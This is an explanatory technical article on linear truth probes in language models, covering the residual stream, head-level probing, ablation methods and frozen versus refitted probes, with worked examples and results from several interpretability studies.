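# Truth Probes Under Ablation: Causal Representation or Redundant Feature in Small and Mid-Size Language Models

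## What a truth probe reads and what an ablation is meant to show

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts, from a language model's internal activations, whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Researchers fit the probe after the model is trained, using statements they already know to be true or false, without changing the model's weights. In an ablation, a researcher deletes the output of one component, or one direction of the activations, while the model runs and observes what changes. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

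Interest in truth probes is partly practical. Language models sometimes output falsehoods even when they seem to have the information needed to avoid them, and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give this as a reason to look for truth in the activations instead of relying on the output. But a probe alone can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds, and ablation is meant to test this.

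### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token alone. Each layer then reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A layer has an attention part, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Since every part only adds, the stream at position $i$ after layer $L$ is a plain sum:

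$$h_i^{(L)} = e_i + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_i^{(l,k)} + m_i^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding, $a_i^{(l,k)}$ is the output of head $k$ in layer $l$, $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward part, and $K$ is the number of heads per layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probe Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In that model, the vector has 4,096 entries and the sum runs over 32 layers.

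The heads move information between positions. Without them, the last position of "The Sun is a planet" would hold no information about the Sun. A head first multiplies the stream at each position $j$ by a matrix to get a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. It then takes a weighted average of these vectors over the current and earlier positions, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where the weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. Finally, it multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result, $a_i = W_O r_i$, to the stream.

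Elhage and colleagues point out that what one part writes stays in the stream until a later part actively cancels it. Different heads can also write into separate subspaces without interacting, so nothing in the architecture prevents the stream from holding several copies of the same information. The formula leaves out the normalisation that each layer applies to the stream before reading it, which rescales the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues set this aside because, up to the scaling, it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The sum itself stays exact, but later layers do not respond in proportion when one of its terms is removed.

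### Building a truth probe

The statements "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" differ in one word and in truth value. A researcher runs the model on each and records the residual stream at one layer and one position, usually the last token. In these models a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the whole statement. Poulis and colleagues end every statement with a full stop and record there, and Marks and Tegmark also use the closing punctuation mark. The full stop is a better choice than the last word because the vector at "star" has to encode that word, which would be enough to separate these two sentences whether or not the model represents their truth.

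One pair is not enough, so the researcher repeats the recording for hundreds or thousands of statements, preferably from fixed templates so that little besides truth varies. The researcher then fits the classifier on some of the statements and holds out the rest for testing. Marks and Tegmark fit on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the other 20%, or on all of a different dataset. The held-out test is essential because activations have so many dimensions. One of their datasets, of negated Spanish–English translations, has 354 statements. With 4,096 numbers per statement, a linear classifier could in general fit any labelling of them perfectly, even a random one.

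Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing with two functions. The model $f$ represents input $x$ at layer $l$ as $f_l(x)$, and the probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to the property of interest. The probe's accuracy depends on $g$ and the probing dataset as well as on $f$.

In a linear probe, $g$ is a weighted sum. The score is $s = w \cdot (h - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation, and a positive score counts as "true". The vector $w$ is the truth direction, and the three common ways to compute it generally give different vectors.

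Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and adjusts $w$ until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can. Poulis and colleagues use this form. The difference of class means needs no optimisation at all: it is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. Marks and Tegmark call the resulting classifier a mass-mean probe.

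The other method, from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), works on pairs of activations. It subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and takes the first principal component of many such differences, the direction along which they vary most. For the two Sun sentences, the subtraction cancels most of what they share. The method can find a direction without truth labels, but it needs a few labelled examples to determine which end corresponds to "true". The order within pairs matters because principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the mean of its inputs. If every difference ran from false to true, this step would remove the truth signal. Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every second difference when they extract functions such as honesty. They also place the statement inside a template that asks about the concept, so the last token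 belongs to a question about truthfulness rather than to the statement.

How far logistic regression and the difference of means can part is easiest to see in two dimensions. Let $y$ be $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and suppose the model writes it along $(1,0)$. Suppose some unrelated feature $f$, say the formality of the wording, varies between $-2$ and $2$ and lies along $(1,1)$:

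$$h = y\,(1,0) + f\,(1,1)$$

Averaging within each class cancels $f$, so the difference of means, $\theta$, points along $(1,0)$, the truth direction. It is a mediocre classifier because its score is proportional to $y + f$, which has the wrong sign whenever $f$ is opposite in sign to $y$ and larger in magnitude. Logistic regression instead finds $(1,-1)$, which cancels $f$ and gives a score proportional to $y$. Marks and Tegmark consider this a weakness of logistic regression because the direction that best separates the classes need not be the one along which the model represents truth. They also show that multiplying $\theta$ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, gives the logistic-regression direction, provided the data are unlimited and both classes have the same covariance.

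### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of held-out statements that fall on the correct side of a threshold, usually zero. With equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing gets 50%. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does without a threshold. It is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big)$$

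A value of 0.5 means the probe orders the statements no better than chance, and 1 means it orders them perfectly. A value near 0 means it orders them backwards, so the information is present with its sign reversed.

Accuracy and AUC can disagree sharply after an ablation. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones scores of 0.6, −0.2 and −0.9. Five of the six scores are on the correct side of zero, so accuracy is 83%. Eight of the nine true–false pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 0.89. If an ablation then lowers every score by 3, all six are negative and accuracy drops to 50%, but AUC is still 0.89 because the order hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the accuracy could conclude that the probe no longer separates true statements from false ones, when only its threshold is off.

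### Ablating a head or a direction

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the two usual ways to remove a head. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, so its term drops out of the sum. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which removes the variation between statements but gives the later layers something closer to their usual input.

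Ablating a head is easy to get wrong in code. Standard implementations concatenate the $r$ vectors of all heads in a layer and multiply the result by a single output matrix, so they never compute each head's output separately. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) explains that the ablation should be applied to the head's slice before that multiplication. The multiplication mixes the heads together, so zeroing a head-sized slice afterward removes part of every head's contribution without fully removing any one head.

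The direct effect of zeroing a head on a linear probe is easy to calculate. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the stream's entries, and the stream is a sum of component outputs, so each head contributes $w \cdot a^{(l,k)}$ to the score, and zeroing the head subtracts that amount. (The Bau Lab splits the model's output in the same way, by applying the matrix that converts the stream into word scores to each term of the sum.) The indirect effect is harder to predict, because every layer between the head and the probe receives an altered stream and adds something different to it. A head above the probed layer has no effect on the probe, so it is worth checking where the ablated heads are before drawing conclusions from a probe that survived.

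To ablate a direction, take a vector $w$ of length 1 and subtract from each activation its component along $w$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

The ablation sets the component along $w$ to zero for every statement, because $w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (h \cdot w)(w \cdot w) = 0$, and leaves everything perpendicular to $w$ unchanged. A frozen probe is one fitted before the ablation and applied unchanged after it. If it uses the direction $w$ and is applied where the edit was made, it must give every statement the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 whether or not the model uses information about truth.

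In the two-dimensional example, what remains depends on which direction is projected out. Projecting out $(1,0)$ leaves $(0, f)$, with no trace of $y$. Projecting out the logistic-regression direction, $(1,-1)$ scaled to length 1, leaves both coordinates equal to $f + y/2$. True statements still have higher values on average, so this projection removes less information about $y$, even though the logistic-regression direction is the better classifier.

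### Two inferences and what they assume

Results of this kind invite two conclusions. The first is "the probe survived, so its direction is not causal". Laid out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Before the ablation, the probe tells true statements from false ones along $w$.
2. A researcher ablates some heads, and the probe still tells them apart.
3. The ablation removed the truth information that the model computes with.
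4. So the probe must be reading something else, and $w$ plays no part in the model's answers.

Step 3 is the hidden premise. If the ablated heads carried only one of several copies of the information, the probe and the model may both be reading a surviving copy, and the direction would have survived whether or not it was causal. Steps 1 and 2 also don't involve the model's answers, even though the conclusion is about them. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes a closely related argument, in which the researcher deletes $w$ itself, finds that the model's task accuracy hardly changes, and concludes that the computation does not depend on what the probe read. This version does measure the model's output, but it still needs step 3.

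The second conclusion is "accuracy fell, so the model uses this direction":

1. A researcher projects $w$ out of the activations.
2. Accuracy falls.
3. The ablation removed the truth information, and the fall is due to its absence.
4. So the model uses $w$ to tell true from false.

The fall in accuracy in step 2 could be the frozen probe's or the model's own. If it is the probe's, the algebra above already guarantees a fall to chance, so we learn nothing about the model from it. If it is the model's accuracy at judging statements, the fall has several possible explanations. The later layers may have relied on that particular coordinate while the same information remained intact in others. The direction may overlap with features that the model needs for different reasons. Or the edit may have done general damage by producing activations of a kind that never occurred in training, as Huang notes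 of zeroed heads. Ablating random heads or random directions for comparison helps to exclude general damage, but does little to exclude the possibility that the information remained in other coordinates.

Jiang gives a two-coordinate example in which both inferences fail. Suppose the activation holds the truth value twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out gives $h' = (0, y)$. If the later layers read the first coordinate, the model's accuracy collapses. If they read the second, its accuracy doesn't change. In both cases $y$ is still available, as a new probe fitted on $h'$ would show, so we can't infer from either outcome whether the model could have managed without the information. Deleting a direction doesn't necessarily delete the information. Researchers call the latter erasure, and it holds only when no probe of a stated kind can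 still read the target above chance.

### Decodable, used, and true

If a probe's held-out AUC is reliably above 0.5, truth is decodable from the layer tested, for that dataset and that kind of probe. This shows only a correlation. Belinkov stresses that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) goes further and argues that models can encode a property incidentally, even when their task does not require it.

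Only an intervention can test whether the model uses the information to produce its output. Zou and colleagues distinguish several kinds of intervention. Stimulating or suppressing the activity tests for a causal effect. Removing it and measuring the loss tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it after a complete removal tests whether it is sufficient. Huang ranks the possible claims, from weakest to strongest, as correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. On this scale, a head ablation that hurts the model more than matched control ablations do shows an intervention effect. To show a specific causal contribution, the harm must also be specific to the task.

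Whether the direction represents truth is a separate question that the other two do not settle. Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to factuality, the truth or falsehood of plain declarative statements. They leave out correct answers to questions, dishonest expressions of opinion, and false statements that a user has asked for. Even under this definition, a direction could track something correlated with truth, such as plausibility, and the model could rely on that for its answers. Deleting the direction would then do the same damage as deleting truth on statements where the two coincide, so ablation cannot distinguish them there.

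## How truth information is spread across attention heads

The probes described so far read the residual stream, where the outputs of all the heads are added together. They can show that truth is decodable at a layer, but not which heads put the information there. A head-level probe reads the output of one head. The researcher records the vector $r^{(l,k)}$ that head $k$ in layer $l$ produces at the last token, fits a linear classifier on it, and repeats this for every head.

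In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this vector $r$ has 128 entries, compared with 4,096 for the residual stream. It comes before the head's output matrix $W_O$, but a linear probe on $r$ can still compute any weighted sum of what the head writes into the stream, since $w \cdot W_O r = (W_O^\top w) \cdot r$.

### One probe per head

Head-level truth probing goes back to Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), who used it in *Inference-Time Intervention* to rank heads and decide which ones to steer. They used LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Each question has several true and several false answers, for a total of 5,918 question–answer pairs. They ran every pair through the model, recorded each head's output at the last token, fitted the probes on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

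The best probe, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly. A few heads did clearly better than the rest, and many in each layer were no better than chance. TruthfulQA has more false answers than true ones (on average 4.1 against 3.2 per question), so a classifier that always answered "false" would get about 56%, not 50%. The 83.3% is also the highest of 1,024 results on the same validation pairs, and picking the maximum favours heads that were lucky. With roughly 1,180 pairs, the standard error from sampling alone is about one percentage point. The best head is still far above chance after allowing for both the uneven classes and the selection.

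Li and colleagues then fitted a second probe on the same head, constrained to be perpendicular to the first. It still beat chance, and they concluded that truth lies in a subspace rather than in a single direction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a second probe can succeed merely because the first one didn't point along the difference between the class means. The two-dimensional example from the previous section, $h = y\,(1,0) + f\,(1,1)$, has only one truth direction, but logistic regression picks $(1,-1)$. The perpendicular direction $(1,1)$ gives a score of $y + 2f$, which is still higher on average for true statements.

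A single probe on the outputs of all the heads together reached 84.4%, only 1.1 points more than the best head. Overfitting may partly explain why the gain was so small, since the probe had about 131,000 inputs and fewer than 5,000 training pairs, but the figure hardly changed when Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis first. The gain would also be small if most of the good heads held the same information.

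### Three meanings of "distributed"

When researchers say that truth is distributed across heads, they can mean any of three things. The heads may hold independent evidence, each with its own partial signal and its own errors. They may hold copies of a truth-value estimate that an earlier layer wrote into the residual stream, including any errors in it. Or they may specialise, so that one head separates true from false statements about cities, another does so for arithmetic, and neither works well outside its own area.

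The effect of ablation depends on how the heads share truth information. Removing half of the heads would gradually weaken a probe that relies on independent evidence from each head, but would barely affect one that reads copies of the same signal. If each head specialises in certain kinds of statement, the removal would make the probe unreliable for some kinds but not others.

A simple model separates independent evidence from copies. Write the probe score of head $k$ as

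$$s_k = \tfrac{d}{2}\,y + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $y$ is the truth value ($\pm 1$) as before, $\varepsilon_k$ is the head's error with variance 1, and $d$ is the gap between the average scores of the two classes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the head's AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let $c$ be the correlation between the errors of any two heads. Averaging $K$ heads then multiplies the gap, measured in standard deviations, by

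$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,c}}.$$

If the heads' errors are independent, $c = 0$ and the factor is $\sqrt{K}$, so averaging 32 heads with an AUC of 0.7 each would give a score with an AUC above 0.99. If the heads share all their errors, $c = 1$ and the factor is 1, so averaging does not improve the AUC.

### How much the heads overlap

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *HalluTracer*. Their detector picks one head in each layer and averages the probe scores over all layers. To test how much the choice of head matters, they fitted a probe on every head of three models, using HaluEval2, a benchmark of true and false statements.

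| Model | Heads per layer | Spread of AUC | Mean correlation | Effective rank | Effective rank as share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 7.3% | 0.65 | 5.7 | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 6.1% | 0.74 | 3.7 | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4.7% | 0.75 | 3.5 | 12.4% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the heads' AUCs within a layer, divided by their mean. The correlation is between the probabilities that two heads in the same layer assign to the same statements. All figures are averages over layers.

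The real spread is probably wider than the reported one, because Guo and colleagues computed each head's AUC on the same data they used to fit its probe. By a rough calculation, a probe with 128 inputs fitted to a few thousand statements would score about 0.6 on those statements even if the head held no information about truth. This brings the weak heads' scores closer to the strong heads' scores, which may explain why the narrow spread seems inconsistent with the many chance-level heads in LLaMA-7B.

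Effective rank turns the correlations into something like a count of separate signals. Take the matrix of correlations between the $H$ heads of a layer and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to $H$. Dividing each by $H$ gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{H} p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is $H$ if the heads are uncorrelated, because each eigenvalue's share is $1/H$, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated, because only one eigenvalue is nonzero.

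One shared truth signal plus noise is enough to account for Llama-2-7B's effective rank of 5.7, so the figure doesn't imply nearly six separate signals. If 32 heads share a single signal, each adds its own unrelated noise, and every pair correlates at 0.65, then one eigenvalue is $1 + 31 \times 0.65 = 21.15$ and the other 31 are 0.35 each, which gives an effective rank of 6.1.

The correlations need correcting because they appear to be computed over true and false statements together. Two heads that both track the label will then correlate even if their errors are unrelated. In the model above, the label contributes $(d^2/4)/(1 + d^2/4)$ to the correlation, which is 0.26 for heads with an AUC of 0.8 and 0.45 for heads with an AUC of 0.9. Heads with independent errors would need an AUC of about 0.97 to correlate at 0.65, but the full detector, which averages all layers, reaches only 0.81 to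 0.84 on this benchmark in these three models. The heads must therefore share errors too. At an AUC of 0.8, the reported correlations imply that $c$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7, which makes 32 heads equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

This suggests that the heads carry copies of the same signal rather than independent evidence, at least within a layer and on one benchmark. The signal may not be truth, since heads that all copied an estimate of plausibility would correlate just as strongly.

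When Guo and colleagues replaced the best head in each layer with a random one, the AUC of the layer average fell by at most 0.7 points across three models and three benchmarks. Using the five best heads per layer instead of one changed the AUC by at most 0.1 points, and using the worst head in every layer lowered it by 0.5 to 3.7 points. Averaging about 30 layers hides much of the weakness of any single head.

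Combining layers helps more. In the same three models, the average over all layers beat the best single layer by 0.6 to 4.2 points of AUC. If the heads do hold copies of one estimate, those copies differ between layers.

### Different heads for different kinds of truth

The correlations can't rule out that heads specialise by subject or task, because they come from a single benchmark. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) started from a similar hypothesis, that different places in the model hold information about the truth of different datasets or about different aspects of the same dataset.

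A logistic-regression probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 82.3% on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets. Much of what the probe detected must have been specific to TruthfulQA, which also casts doubt on how far the 83.3% for LLaMA-7B's best head reflects truth in general.

Liu and colleagues then assembled 49 datasets. They trained on 41 of them and kept the other eight, which belong to three tasks absent from the training data, for testing. The procedure for Llama-2-7B-chat was:

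1. Fit 1,024 preliminary probes, one per head, on the pooled training data.
2. For each of the 41 datasets, pick the head or heads whose probes classify its validation examples most accurately.
3. Join the outputs of all the chosen heads into one long vector and fit the final probe on that.

On the unseen tasks, the final probe scored 69.2% with logistic regression and 70.5% with the difference of means, compared with 64.8% for asking the model whether the answer was correct. Liu and colleagues report a 14-point gain over the probe trained only on TruthfulQA, but this mostly reflects the variety of the training data. The TruthfulQA probe could also draw on many heads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining them.

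The selection results are also ambiguous. One or two heads per dataset worked best, and adding more slightly lowered accuracy. With one head per dataset, the final probe uses at most 41 of the 1,024 heads. This pattern would appear if heads were specialised, since each dataset would need only its own specialised head. It would also appear if heads carried copies of the same signal, since a few dozen would already contain that signal and the rest would add mainly noise. Individual heads also contain redundancy. In tests on single datasets, half of a head's 128 entries were enough to match the accuracy of all of them.

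Checking whether the same heads score well on different data is a more direct way to look for specialisation. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) make relevant comparisons in *The Truth Stays in the Family*. They give each head a Truth Score, the validation accuracy of its probe, and test whether heads keep their scores after fine-tuning. Their labels concern faithfulness to a given context, such as a passage or an image, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a head tracks truth about the world.

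The model families that Choi and colleagues probed include the chat model Vicuna-7B with two models built from it to handle images, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, and Qwen2.5-7B with two multimodal descendants. When they probed parent and descendant in comparable ways, the Truth Scores of matching heads correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. Scores that were mostly sampling noise couldn't agree so closely between two models, so the differences between heads are real, even where they are small. When the parent and descendant got different datasets, the correlation in the Vicuna family fell to between 0.51 and 0.64. Some heads are therefore better than others on both datasets, but the ranking also depends on the data, so some heads may specialise. It is unclear how much they do, because the comparison changes the model and sometimes the type of input along with the dataset.

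Choi and colleagues attribute the inheritance to the weights, because fine-tuning changes the attention heads very little. By their measure, the average difference between Vicuna-7B and its descendants is about 0.03, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which has a separate origin. The Truth Scores of Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B correlate at only 0.04 to 0.08, and Choi and colleagues infer that truthful heads are specific to a lineage.

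This last inference is doubtful because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Reordering a layer's heads, together with their matrices, doesn't change what the model computes. So there is no reason to expect the fifth head in a given layer of Mistral-7B to resemble the fifth head in the same layer of Vicuna-7B, even if both models contain heads with the same function. The near-zero correlation shows that the scores don't match by position, but unrelated models could still develop similar truthful heads in different positions.

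### Why a readable head may not have computed anything

Suppose that by layer 10 the stream at some position $j$ contains the truth value $y$ along a direction $t$. A head in layer 14 that attends to position $j$ then outputs

$$r_i = A_{ij}\,y\,W_V t + \text{other terms}.$$

A probe can decode $y$ from the head's output if its value matrix $W_V$ doesn't send $t$ to zero and the other terms don't obscure the signal. Earlier layers determined the truth value, and the head only moved it. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so probes on many of them can decode the same upstream estimate. This common source is also the simplest explanation for the shared errors in the HaluEval2 results.

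In the TruthfulQA experiment, Li and colleagues supplied the answer as part of the input and recorded the heads at its last token. The heads they ranked therefore can't have produced that answer, and at most took part in evaluating it.

A head can also be necessary for telling true statements from false ones even if a truth probe on it has low accuracy. For example, the head that brings information about the Sun to the end of "The Sun is a planet" might have nearly the same output for "The Sun is a star". A probe on that head would then barely separate the two sentences, even though later layers could depend on its output to tell them apart. Ranking heads by probe accuracy can therefore miss a head that is necessary for the computation and favour one that only passes the result along.

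## What happens to a truth probe when heads and layers are removed

To find out whether later layers rely on a head, a researcher has to remove it and measure again. The result depends on which heads they remove, how many they remove at once, what they put in place of the missing output, and whether they refit the probe afterwards. If a removed head is far below the probe, the layers in between may make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

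### Which heads, and how many

Zeroing a head's slice after the output matrix instead of before it can change which heads appear to matter. Huang compared the two versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and found that their effects correlated at only 0.057. No head appeared among the five most important in both versions.

With the error fixed, Huang picked the five heads whose removal did the most harm on half of the examples in a word-copying task, then tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. But it also lowered the log-probability by about 0.27 on an arithmetic task. The difference between the tasks was not reliably larger than for random heads (p = 0.078, and p = 0.274 in a larger rerun).

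An ablation study of a truth probe needs two comparisons. Removing random heads from the same layers would show how much accuracy the probe loses from ablation in general. Testing a second probe for something unrelated, such as the topic of the statement, under the same ablation would show whether the loss is specific to truth.

Measures of attention patterns, like probe accuracy, can miss important heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), describes an influential head that only ablation revealed.

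The effect of removing a head also depends on which other heads remain. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of every head in four Llama 3 models by a number between 0 and 1, and adjusted these numbers from ten random starting points to make the correct answers as likely as possible. In Llama-3.2-3B, 68% of the heads helped with a syntax task in at least one run, but only 1.5% helped in every run. Removing heads one at a time can therefore understate their importance. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a task score of 0.843 fell to between 0.596 and 0.831 when one of four heads was removed, and to 0.151 when all four were removed.

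### What replaces a head's output

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference dataset and the variation around that average:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resampling ablation, as defined in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), replaces the output with the one from a different, randomly selected input, $x'$.

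Suppose a linear probe with direction $w$ reads the stream immediately after the attention part has written to it, before any other computation. If the score was $s$ before the ablation, it becomes:

| Replacement | New score |
|---|---|
| Zero | $s - w\cdot\mu - w\cdot\delta(x)$ |
| Mean | $s - w\cdot\delta(x)$ |
| Another input's output | $s - w\cdot\delta(x) + w\cdot\delta(x')$ |

The scores after zero and mean ablation differ by $w\cdot\mu$, which is the same for every statement, so both ablations rank the statements identically and give the same AUC. Only a frozen probe's accuracy can differ. Resampling adds the contribution of an unrelated statement, including any truth signal it carried. This noise usually lowers the AUC further.

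Any difference in AUC between zero and mean ablation must therefore come from computation between the head and the probe. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that such a difference can arise because later components are adapted to the head's average output, so zeroing even an irrelevant head can give them inputs unlike any in training.

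Zeroing an attention head's output and replacing it with its mean can give very different results, as a 2026 experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B showed. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, which expresses an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features, and examined a feature that activates when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that this head drives the feature, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% increase from head 2, which had almost no effect when zeroed.

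This disagreement probably comes partly from the measurement. The experiment replaced the head's output with its mean over the same kind of text later used to measure the feature's average activity. Mean ablation would therefore leave the head's average direct contribution almost unchanged, so it was very unlikely to show a large drop. The simplest explanation is that head 3 adds a large, nearly constant amount to the feature. Tracking a truth probe's average score, rather than how well it separates true from false statements, would be the equivalent mistake.

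In other experiments, zero and mean ablation give similar results. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference well within the spread between runs. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) compared replacement values for individual attention neurons in OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B. Zero and mean ablation did similar damage, and random resampling did by far the most.

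*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that mean ablation can fail if the researcher computes a separate mean for each token position. The longest prompt may be the only one that reaches the last position, in which case the mean there is just its own activation and the ablation removes nothing. Statements in a truth dataset differ in length, so their full stops fall at different positions. Averaging over the full stops of all statements, with equal numbers of true and false ones, avoids the problem.

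### Frozen and refitted probes

After the ablation, a frozen probe tests whether the original direction still separates true from false statements, and a refitted probe tests whether any direction does. If only the refitted probe works, the information is still there, but the frozen probe no longer decodes it correctly. If neither works, that kind of probe can no longer decode truth, although a different kind might.

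A refitted probe can also pick up on side effects of the ablation, so the researcher must test it on held-out statements, as with the original probe. If two statements differ in only one word, both must go in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise the probe could learn something about the topic from one statement and use it to classify the other.

### Removing layers after the peak

The most detailed evidence on small models comes from *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a paper by a single independent researcher (Vicidomini, 2026). It covers 14 models of roughly 0.5 to 3 billion parameters from six families, including Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2. Vicidomini built 250 pairs of sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of factual prompts that each have a true and a false completion. The sentences in each pair differ only in the completion, and Vicidomini recorded the residual stream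 at a closing full stop.

Vicidomini also took measurements without the final full stop. With the full stop, the AUC at the embeddings, before any layer has run, is exactly 0.5 because both sentences end in the same token. Without it, the AUC ranged from 0.480 to 0.549 across six models. Omitting the full stop also shrank the average advantage of a logistic probe over a single simple direction from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth would therefore have seemed to lie almost entirely along one direction, even though that direction partly reflected the identity of the last word.

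To find this direction, which Vicidomini calls the truth axis, he takes the difference $d_i$ between the true and false activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences are largest. Formally, it is the top eigenvector of

$$\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top}.$$

The method resembles that of Zou and colleagues, but it doesn't subtract the mean of the differences first. Swapping the two sentences of a pair turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$ and leaves the sum unchanged, so the axis doesn't depend on which sentence is labeled "true".

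The axis separates true statements from false ones only moderately well on this material. At the best layer for each model, which Vicidomini calls the peak, its AUC ranged from 0.616 to 0.876, and a logistic probe's ranged from 0.644 to 0.903. One likely reason is that the models don't know many of the facts. When given 200 of the prompts, they correctly completed between 26% and 42%.

Vicidomini then fitted the axis separately on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts at the peak. Attention had the higher AUC in all 14 models. Its lead ranged from 0.006 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (0.865 against 0.859) to 0.137 in the larger of two Granite models (0.822 against 0.685). Vicidomini counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 0.03, and the lead does not exceed that in four models (the three versions of Qwen2.5-3B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B).

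Both sentences of a pair end in the same full stop, so any difference at that position must arrive through attention, and the feed-forward layers there can only transform it. This gives attention a built-in advantage, so its lead doesn't show that the heads compute whether the statement is true.

For the ablation, Vicidomini zeroed the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs or both in the three layers after the peak, and refitted the axis at the end of the third. If $p$ is the peak layer, $a^{(l)}$ the combined output of all heads in layer $l$, and $m^{(l)}$ the feed-forward output, the stream at that point is

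$$h^{(p+3)} = h^{(p)} + \sum_{l=p+1}^{p+3}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right).$$

These are the held-out AUCs for the nine models in the experiment:

| Model | Intact | Attention off | Feed-forward off | Both off ("frozen") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.815 | 0.793 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.846 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.551 | 0.531 | 0.744 | 0.691 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.740 | 0.593 | 0.847 | 0.785 |
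| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.574 | 0.536 | 0.785 | 0.748 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.555 | 0.527 | 0.664 | 0.616 |
| Phi-2 | 0.655 | 0.630 | 0.711 | 0.694 |
| Granite-1B | 0.607 | 0.562 | 0.682 | 0.662 |
| Granite-3B | 0.570 | 0.581 | 0.701 | 0.682 |

"Frozen" in the last column refers to the residual stream, not the probe. Zeroing both parts leaves only $h^{(p)}$ in the sum, so the stream leaves the third layer exactly as it entered the first. The values in this column are therefore those at the peak, and Vicidomini didn't need a separate run to get them.

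The frozen column is the clearest case of a probe surviving an ablation for an uninteresting reason. After all heads and feed-forward parts are removed from three consecutive layers, the probe still performs as well as it does at the peak, because what earlier layers wrote is still in the residual stream. This would be true whether or not the model uses the direction. The intact values are lower than the frozen ones, as expected, because Vicidomini chose the peak as the layer where the axis works best.

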